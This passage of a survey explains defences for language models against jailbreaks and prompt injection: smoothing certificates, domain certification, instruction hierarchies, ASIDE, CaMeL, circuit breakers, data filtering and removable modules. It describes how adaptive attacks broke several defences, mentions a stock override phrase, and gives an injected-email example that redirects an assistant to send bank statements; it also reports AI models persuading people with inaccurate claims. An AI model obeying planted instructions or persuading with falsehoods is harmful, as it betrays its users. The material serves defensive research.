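With $r$ at 80%, ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time. But voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so with $r$ at 40%, ten copies stop the attack only 37% of the time, and a hundred copies about 3%.

To calculate $r$, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the added text change, and otherwise works. They called such an attack $k$-unstable. The certificate then comes from counting how often random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the added text.

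In tests on two open-weight models, the defence cut the success rate of one optimised attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It only halved the success rate, on Vicuna and GPT-4, of attacks in which another language model rewords the request in ordinary prose. The defence also needs $N$ runs of the model for each prompt, and altering the text makes the model perform worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a common-sense reasoning test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, models often replied that the question made no sense, and some standard judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

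Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the $k$-unstable assumption and found that it rarely holds. As more characters change, the attack success rate falls along a curve but doesn't reach zero. For Llama 2 and one type of change, they fitted

$$\text{success rate}(k)=0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which never falls below 1.3%. They replaced the strict assumption with a weaker one, that an attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters have changed. For an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, their curve gives a $k$ of 6, and they calculate that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

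This is more realistic, but the curve averages over many attacks, while each vote is taken on copies of a single attack. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of random changes, and a vote over ten copies would then stop nearly every attack. It could also mean that one attack in twenty survives every change. Voting would not stop that attack, and an attacker who found it would use it every time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that their figures may not hold for other attacks or for models larger than the two they tested, which had seven billion parameters each.

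More recent work improves the altered copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first damage each copy and then repair it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, so that the model receives normal text. They prove that any defence of this type succeeds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$r\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}.$$

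For a 99% guarantee, $r$, the rate at which the model refuses altered copies, must be at least 98% with ten copies or 65% with a hundred. The theorem is correct, but it assumes a value for $r$, which is what a defender most needs to establish. Nobody can measure $r$ for an attack that does not exist yet, and the theorem gives no guarantee if $r$ is below 50%.

### How many changes a certificate covers

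Some smoothing certificates assume only that the attacker can change a limited number of tokens. In one version, the system hides most of the prompt at random, classifies what remains, repeats this many times, and takes the majority verdict. If the attacker changes one token out of 100 and the system keeps ten tokens each time, about 90% of the samples don't contain the changed token, so the majority verdict is hard to overturn.

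*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and reports certificates for about 15 changed tokens on average while showing the model 70% of the prompt. The paper's proof does not support those certificates. Let $\rho$ be the share of views that contain no changed token. The proof requires the winning verdict to lead by more than $2(1-\rho)$, although the theorem states the weaker condition $1-2\rho$. When the model sees 70% of the tokens, only 30% of views omit a single changed token, so the verdict would have to lead by more than 140 percentage points. No lead can exceed 100, so the proof certifies no changes at that setting. With 10% of a 100-token prompt visible, it could certify up to six changes for a perfect classifier, but the model would have to judge the request from ten scattered tokens.

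Chen, Wei and colleagues obtained much smaller numbers with a more careful calculation. Their system replaces tokens at random and records how often a safety detector flags the result. To find the worst case, they assume that the detector's mistakes fall wherever they help the attacker most, which makes the calculation a version of the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items into a limited space). For a detector built on GPT-4o, the certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens on average. For one built on Llama 3 8B, it covered 6.41 substitutions, but only within a region at the end of the prompt. An attacker who can rewrite the whole request can easily change more than six tokens.

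### Keeping a model on its subject

All the certificates so far start from a particular prompt and cover changes to it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proved a bound that holds for every prompt, at the price of restricting what the model may talk about. Suppose a health service wants a chatbot that answers medical questions and nothing else. It runs a capable general model $L$ alongside a small guide model $G$, which has learned only from medical text. $L$ reads the user's prompt $x$ and proposes a response $y$ of $N_y$ tokens. The system accepts the response only if

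$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN_y,$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. Otherwise $L$ tries again, and after $T$ rejections the system declines to answer. The chance that the combined system $M$ gives any particular response then satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN_y}\,T\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The bound holds because the system returns a response $y$ only if $L(y\mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$, and $y$ has at most $T$ chances to be returned. The guide $G$ does not receive the prompt $x$ as input, so an attacker cannot raise this limit by changing the prompt.

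With $k=5$ and $T=1$, if a 20-token response is about tax fraud and the guide gives each token a probability of about one in a thousand, or $2^{-10}$, the limit is $2^{100}\times2^{-200}=2^{-100}$. If the response is an ordinary medical answer of the same length and the guide gives each token a probability of one in eight, the limit is $2^{100}\times2^{-60}=2^{40}$. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit has no effect and the answer can go through.

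The researchers tried the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With $k$ set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic text, the limit was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic samples in all three subjects. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The unrestricted model answered 73.4% of questions correctly on PubMedQA, a test drawn from medical research. A limit of $10^{-5}$ on each off-topic response in the test set reduced the score to 66.7%, and a limit of $10^{-10}$ reduced it to 47.7%.

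The bound applies to each response separately. A service that receives ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year, so a response with a bound of $10^{-9}$ should appear less than once every three years. But if a thousand different off-topic responses each had that bound, about 315 of them could appear a year, and the number of possible off-topic responses is far larger than a thousand. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the total, because there are too many responses and no precise description of the forbidden set. They instead check the bound on a finite sample of off-topic text.

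The guide also may not distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a false statement that a drug is safe in pregnancy could pass as easily as a true statement that it is not. Because the guide does not use the prompt, it could accept "once a year" both as an answer about tax returns and as advice on how often to shower. The method can therefore keep a medical chatbot from writing election propaganda, but it offers little protection against medical misinformation. It offers even less for a general assistant, since almost no subject is off-topic there.

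### Guarantees that depend on a judge

Other methods bound the rate of harmful output directly, which requires a definition of harm. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a fixed guardrail model, which takes a prompt and a response and assigns categories such as violence or hate. A system's risk is the probability that this model labels its output unsafe. The method gives an upper limit on that risk for one configuration of the system, at a chosen level of confidence, and can also list the configurations that stay below a chosen threshold. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also uses a classifier to label responses as harmful. Developers can train the model on the harmful responses that its search finds, but each bound holds for only one prompt.

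These guarantees cover what the judge will label as harmful. They support a claim about harm itself only if the judge's errors are known, and those errors matter more when the same judge also screens the output. Suppose a model writes 1,000 articles, 50 of which contain dangerous falsehoods, and the judge flags 40 of the 50. After the system removes those 40, the judge flags none of the rest, so the measured risk is zero. Ten dangerous articles remain, and running the same judge again will not detect them. To detect misinformation, the judge would also have to distinguish true claims from false ones.

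*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* depends less on a judge's opinion, because its test examples are already labeled. Of the guardrail prompts it can certify, it selects the one that blocks the fewest harmless queries. But people or programs had to supply those labels, and their mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

One could instead try to prove that the judge follows its own rules. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes itself as the first formal check of whether a guardrail classifier enforces its constitution. It represents harmful content as regions in a numerical space and searches each region for a point that the classifier would pass. It tested three toxicity classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the regions were boxes, it found such a point in every configuration, so none of the classifiers had a complete guarantee. These points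 may not correspond to sentences that anyone could type, so they are not necessarily usable jailbreaks.

A less strict certificate measured how much of the harmful region each classifier covers. At the best threshold, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A stricter threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%, but stricter thresholds generally also block more harmless text. The largest classifier did not have the best coverage, so a developer cannot assume a more capable classifier is easier to certify.

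### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more ambitious programme, which aims to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world and not only about text. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

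A drug pump makes a simple illustration. Suppose that a patient's body clears half of a drug every hour, that the pump can add at most 5 units an hour, and that more than 10 units is dangerous. The clearance rate is the world model and the 10-unit limit is the specification. If the level is 10 or below now, then in an hour it will be at most

$$0.5\times10+5=10,$$

and the same reasoning applies to every later hour. The level therefore never passes 10, whatever dose the AI chooses within the pump's range. This is a real guarantee over all inputs, and it does not require anyone to understand how the AI makes its decisions.

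But the proof depends on the world model. If a patient with kidney disease clears only 20% of the drug an hour, repeated maximum doses will push the level towards 25, which puts the patient in danger even though the proof contains no mistake.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who helped write the 2024 paper, has worked on a probabilistic version that allows for this kind of uncertainty. Emde and colleagues cite him as an advocate of upper bounds on harmful behaviour. In his approach, the guardrail uses several theories of how the world works, weighted by how well they fit the evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the patient clears the drug slowly, which would make a planned series of doses dangerous. The estimated probability of harm is then 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the plan. A more cautious guardrail would use the most dangerous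 theory that is still plausible. Both versions need at least one theory that is close to the truth, and both need to be able to calculate the weights.

Critics of the programme object that nobody can write the specification or a sufficient world model for the systems people most worry about. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what readers do with its output, and the specification would have to define which outcomes count as harm. To rule out misinformation, the specification would also need a usable definition of falsehood, which is itself hard to write.

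Proponents reply that a specification can cover one type of harm in one setting, so a guarantee need not describe the whole world or all human values. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic. If the pump's engineers assume that every patient clears only 20% of the drug an hour, a maximum dose of 2 units keeps the level at or below $0.8\times10+2=10$. Most patients then get less than they could safely take, much as Anthropic's safety margin blocks some harmless answers. Proponents also expect AI to help write the models and proofs, since a small, trusted program can check a proof even if it was very hard to find.

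This reply is convincing for a pump, and perhaps for a power grid or a factory, where engineers already have good models and can measure the harm. It is much less so for a general chat model. The published certificates cover small changes to a prompt, a single subject or a judge's verdicts, and in May 2026 researchers were still only beginning to verify small guardrail classifiers. The 2024 paper presents its methods as research that could plausibly produce guarantees. If regulators required developers to prove safety above some capability threshold, as the paper recommends, they would in effect ban general chat models above that threshold until the research succeeded.

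## The view that models should be built differently

Chat models might be easier to secure if their designers had planned for attackers from the start. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) draw on the history of computer security to argue this in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*. They see safety training as an arms race in which developers block one attack and attackers find another. One stock phrase telling OpenAI's models to ignore their earlier instructions worked from September 2022 to July 2024.

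Their closest parallel is memory corruption. A program in the language C may reserve space for 100 numbers and then write a 101st, which overwrites whatever the computer had stored next to them. Attackers can use such errors to make the computer run their data as commands. Despite decades of patching, memory errors still make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Languages such as Rust and Python largely prevent these errors by not letting a program write outside its reserved space. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot win an arms race while code and data have no clear boundary, but can sometimes avoid the race by changing the environment.

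Proponents of redesign also argue that a new jailbreak takes far less work than a new defence, so defenders who only react will fall behind. They further argue that security that engineers add late tends to leave gaps, such as the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

The comparison with memory errors fits prompt injection well, because the model treats the attacker's data as a command. It fits jailbreaks less well, because a user is entitled to give a chat model commands. The difficulty is deciding which ones the model should carry out, and a better boundary between commands and data would not help with that. Whether a new design could solve the problem therefore depends on whether the attacker is the user or someone else whose data the model reads.

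### Separating instructions from data inside the model

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI adopted. The developer trains the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and both over material such as web pages. StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, puts instructions and data in separate blocks marked off by special tokens. Its developers also train the model on examples of attacks, so it learns to ignore commands in the data block.

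Both methods teach the boundary through examples, so the model can still get it wrong. Williams-King and colleagues note that jailbreaks kept exploiting the confusion between system and user text after OpenAI introduced its hierarchy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested StruQ with a language model that proposed attacks and learned from the score each one received. The attacking model succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the system's own instructions. Meta SecAlign, a later defence that also trains on attacks, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% succeeded when Nasr and colleagues used a search program to adapt the attacks to it.

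Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model itself. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The word "delete" normally gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from a web page, so the model has to work out from context whether it is part of a command. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair by the rule

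$$(a,b)\mapsto(-b,a).$$

For example, $(3,1)$ becomes $(-1,3)$, which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters for the model to learn. The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate based on the text's source. An attacker who writes an email therefore cannot get its words marked as instructions, whatever the email contains.

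The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no attacks among them. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scored well if it carried out the instruction only when it was in the instruction part. ASIDE raised the scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models, which distinguished the two parts with marker tokens and a prompt. The models remained about as useful.

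On one set of instructions hidden in ordinary text, ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set, it reduced the rate from 45.6% to 28.1%, and in a few tests particular models did worse with ASIDE than without it. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else. The model then obeyed the injected text almost twice as often.

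So the guarantee is only that later layers receive a perfectly clear signal that a token is data. Nothing forces them to act on it. If each malicious email had an independent 4.9% chance of success, someone who sent 20 would have about a 63% chance that at least one worked. That is better than the 96% chance at the old rate, but much worse than a parameterised query, which stops SQL injection every time. The tests also used standard sets of attacks in single exchanges, and StruQ's history suggests that results would be worse against an attacker who adapts to ASIDE.

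### Separating them in the surrounding system

Ordinary code can enforce a boundary more reliably than a trained model can. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to assistants that use tools such as email and file storage. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces the design to Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use any tools.

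This division protects the plan because hidden text in an email never reaches the model that chooses the steps. But an attacker could still corrupt the data that a correct plan uses. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Ben's latest email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the file. If someone has tampered with the email, the quarantined model may extract the attacker's address, and the assistant will follow the plan and send the contract there.

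CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value that the assistant handles. One records where the value came from and the other records who may read it. Before each use of a tool, the program that runs the plan passes the values and their tags to a policy, which is also ordinary code and answers "allow" or "deny". A policy for the contract might be

$$\text{allow}(\text{send } f \text{ to } r)\iff r\in\text{Readers}(f).$$

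If only the user and Ben may read the contract, the policy blocks sending it to the attacker's address, however persuasive the email was. The tags must also carry over when the assistant combines material. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben should be able to read a summary of both.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using assistants, while completing a comparable share of its tasks. The rule about the contract does not depend on how anyone words the email, which is a stronger reason than this score to expect CaMeL to withstand new attacks.

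The guarantee is only as reliable as the tags, the policies and the program that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, because some of its features make a program hard to analyse before it runs and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and recommends a language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to write rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan in advance. Such a rule might forbid the assistant from sending an email after opening a medical file unless the user has approved it.

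Even a perfect version of CaMeL would leave some attacks possible. An email can still contain a false invoice, and the quarantined model can write a misleading summary of the email. Some tasks also conflict with the design. If the user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the plan has to come from the email, which CaMeL prevents.

### The malicious email and the false news story

Suppose an assistant reads an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The planner wrote its plan without seeing those instructions, so the plan contains no such step. If the plan did include sending a statement, the policy would check the address against the permitted readers. Both protections rely on where the text came from, so the software doesn't need to understand the email or judge whether it is harmful.

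Suppose the user asks for a news report falsely saying that a city has closed half its polling stations. CaMeL allows the request because it comes from the user, whom the system trusts, and the plan's only step is to write an article for that same user. ASIDE leaves the request unrotated, correctly marking it as an instruction. Both designs work as intended, and the user gets the false story unless the model itself refuses.

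Treating the user's words as data would not solve this, because a general assistant has to take instructions from its user. It can work for a translation service, where the developer sets one task and the user supplies only the text. ASIDE made models somewhat better at resisting users who tried to override such a task. Average attack success fell by about nine percentage points on two tests, by less than three on another and not at all on a fourth.

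An instruction hierarchy offers slightly more, since a developer can put a rule against false news in the system prompt, where it overrides the user's request if the two conflict. But to know whether they conflict, the model must judge whether the polling stations have really closed and whether the user is writing a hoax, a novel or a class exercise, which safety training already requires it to do.

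Tracking sources could still stop the assistant from posting the article to a hundred accounts, because posting is an action that code can check. It would not stop the user from copying the text and posting it themselves.

### Making harmful answers break down

Circuit breakers are meant to work regardless of who sends a request or how they word it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that attacks vary endlessly, but all of them must lead the model to produce a harmful answer. They therefore trained models so that the internal states behind harmful answers no longer lead to useful text. Circuit breakers change these states themselves, whereas an activation classifier reads them and stops the answer from outside.

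The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that would have prompted them, because the request might trigger a refusal and hide the state the researchers want to change. The other contains ordinary conversations and some correct refusals. Let $h$ be the original model's internal state and $h'$ the state of the model in training. The training minimises

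$$c_s\max\left(0,\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)+c_r\|h-h'\|,$$

where the first term uses the harmful text and the second uses the ordinary text. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a harmful answer with the original state $(3,4)$, an unchanged model has a penalty of 1. Moving the state to $(4,3)$ reduces the penalty only to 0.96, while moving it to $(4,-3)$ removes it. The second term keeps the states for ordinary text close to where they were. At first $c_s$ is much larger than $c_r$, and the two become equal by the end.

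The researchers tested the method on HarmBench with attacks they had not used in training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Computer-optimised text added | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Request reworded by another language model | 18.7% | 7.5% |
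| Input embeddings changed directly | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average over all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. For Mistral 7B, a less safe model, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. The results were striking, particularly when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, a weakness that Qi and colleagues' recovery training also addressed.

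In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of learning attacker against circuit breakers and reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. This may be because a model can reach a harmful answer through internal states unlike those in the training examples, although the success rate alone does not establish this.

The figure also doesn't show how much harder circuit breakers made the attack. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. But the original argument that circuit breakers would work against any attack is no longer tenable.

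Open-weight models raise a further problem because anyone can retrain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, with no harmful examples, quickly made circuit breakers ineffective. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could remove the protection by accident.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

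O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. Even if a jailbreak gets such a model to answer, it cannot extract a fact the model never learned and cannot work out.

They built a filter for text about biological threats. Its first stage looked for key terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. These documents made up about 92% of the pretraining data. The strictest version discarded the rest. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

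The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to score each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

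Fine-tuning was the more demanding test. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Further training on ordinary text did not restore any of the knowledge.

This protection only delays attackers, as the researchers accept. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which stand in for genuinely dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to create, and the real material would be harder to collect. They acknowledge that better attacks could probably extract more from their models.

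Filtered models can also use a missing fact if someone supplies it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models used it about as readily as an ordinary model would be expected to. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, so the two methods covered different weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

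Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data without its unwanted parts. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The effect grew with model size, and with filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in medicine as without it.

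That figure describes how little the remaining text teaches a model about medicine. An attacker who fine-tunes on medical text has a much easier task. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuning on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Viral proteins had been filtered out of the training data, and fine-tuning on the excluded families could restore almost all of the lost ability. Larger models needed more computation to recover, so filtering was more durable at scale, though still not permanent.

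It may be possible to lengthen the delay. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training steps, which make a model better at predicting its training text, with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical research as after filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. That could matter a great deal where suitable text is scarce, but much less where anyone can download it.

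### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as from people who want to make weapons, and the model still learns from any dangerous document the filter misses. Several groups have therefore tried to store dangerous knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some of a model's parameters for a dangerous subject and blocks text labelled with that subject from changing its other parameters. Once the reserved parameters have specialised, unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change them more than the rest, so the method can partly correct for missing labels.

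Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a system called GRAM. It adds small modules to the feed-forward layers of a network, with one module for each restricted subject. If $E_1$ is the core of a layer, $E_2,\ldots,E_N$ are its modules and $x$ is its input, the layer's output is

$$E_1(x)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_iE_i(x).$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 if the developer has switched module $i$ on and 0 otherwise. During training, virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. The developer can later switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run.

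To measure how much knowledge of a subject remains after removal, the researchers found the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject equally badly. For example, if the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and GRAM without its virology module predicts virology text only as well as that model did after 6,000 steps, GRAM's score is 0.6. A lower score means better removal, but even a model that has seen no virology will score above zero, because general knowledge of English helps it predict virology papers.

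GRAM closely matched models trained separately on filtered data in tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions, while GRAM needed one. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with a score of 0.60 against 0.85. Removal became more effective as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

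The tests of whether an attacker could recover the knowledge were fairly mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They do not know whether later safety training would weaken the separation, or whether the results would hold for the largest commercial models.

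Developers would prefer to move knowledge within a finished model without retraining it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method for attempting this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The method moves dangerous knowledge into new parts and then deletes those parts. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score in the rest of the model, and a further clean-up removed this remainder. Fine-tuning has often reversed attempts to remove knowledge after training, so the method's usefulness depends largely on whether the clean-up withstands fine-tuning.

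### Can missing knowledge prevent misinformation?

These methods look most promising for rare, precise knowledge. If only a small fraction of the training text explains how to modify a virus, a developer can remove that text and the model will lose little else. But writing a false news story takes the ability to write in the style of news, invent quotations and make a sequence of events sound plausible. A model learns those skills from true reports, novels and much of its other training text, so removing the skills would ruin it for ordinary writing.

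Removing false articles would not help much either. The user can supply the false claim in one sentence, just as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the missing biology, and the model only has to expand it. A model trained without common conspiracy theories might also be worse at explaining why they are wrong.

Experiments with other harmful text support this doubt. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two groups who filtered toxic and other harmful material from pretraining data. After safety training, these models were sometimes less resistant to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. This is still a hypothesis, and none of these experiments measured misinformation, but it seems likely to apply there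 too, since writing a false story relies on a general skill and a willingness to use it.

Removable modules have the same problem. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap substantially, and writing a false report overlaps almost entirely with writing a true one. A developer might remove specialised knowledge that makes some disinformation more convincing, such as the details of a particular voting system. That would make a few false stories less accurate, but it would also make the model somewhat less helpful to people who want to know how the voting system works.

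### The methods compared

| Method | Attacker covered | Kind of assurance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy and StruQ | People who hide instructions in data; the hierarchy also covers users who try to override the developer | Test results; an adaptive attacker beat StruQ in every case tested | Extra training |
| ASIDE | People who hide instructions in text that the software can identify as data | Certain labels, but only test results for behaviour | Changed input layer and fine-tuning |
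| CaMeL | People who use hidden instructions to trigger or redirect actions | Rules in code, subject to correct tags, policies and software | Two models, policies for each tool and less flexibility |
| Circuit breakers | Users who seek harmful answers | Test results; a later attack reached 100% | Extra training, with little loss of usefulness |
| Pretraining data filtering | Users, and people who fine-tune open-weight models | Measured delay, which enough suitable data can overcome | Training from scratch and loss of legitimate knowledge |
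| Removable modules | Users without access to a module, and people with limited means to fine-tune | Test results on models of up to 5 billion parameters | More complex pretraining and a slightly larger model |

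## The view that harm must be stopped outside the model

A model that can write a true news story can also write a false one, and neither retraining nor redesign has separated the two skills. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself, because whether a text does harm usually depends on who uses it and how, and the model has no information about either. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

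### The same text in different hands

The clearest example given for this view is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any email at all.

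If 1,000 people ask for the same urgent reminder and five are criminals who will use it as a phishing email, a rule based only on the request has to treat all 1,000 alike. Refusing everyone stops the five criminals and blocks 995 honest users. Refusing half of them at random stops two or three criminals and blocks about 500 honest users. Better training can't improve on this, because nothing in the request separates the two groups. Ball and colleagues proved something similar for disguised prompts and a specially built model, but the phishing example doesn't depend on either.

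Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers may one day fix jailbreaks, but their argument for stopping harm outside the model would still apply if every refusal worked as intended. Even if a model never wrote a false sentence, a propagandist could use it to summarise news stories accurately and then add misleading context. A report that a man died two weeks after a vaccination may be true, but it misleads readers if it leaves out how many people die in any two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

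Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves because a model cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, since honest users would lose far less than if it blocked all emails. A 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes this point further. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

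Events since then partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote that to guarantee a model never helps a bioterrorist, it would have to refuse all bioengineering requests, and Anthropic's first safety margin for Fable 5 came close to doing that. Better rules and training data later let the company narrow the margin, so refusals need not be so broad. But professional biologists still need vetted access, which supplies the information the model lacks about who is asking. This vetting happens outside the model, so it is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although the developer runs it.

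### Attention and persuasion

Another reason to look beyond the model, in the case of misinformation, is that making text easier to produce may change little if readers' time is scarce. A campaign's influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. If a propagandist publishes a hundred times as many articles for the same readers, who have no more time to read, the average article gets a hundredth of the audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. They add that limited attention and settled opinions have long made it hard to change minds on a large scale. On this argument, closing a network of fake accounts should do more good than stopping a model from writing their posts.

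The same paper has some of the best evidence on the other side. The researchers, several of them at UK AISI, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3.

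The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 experimental conditions. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

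Most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI model raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

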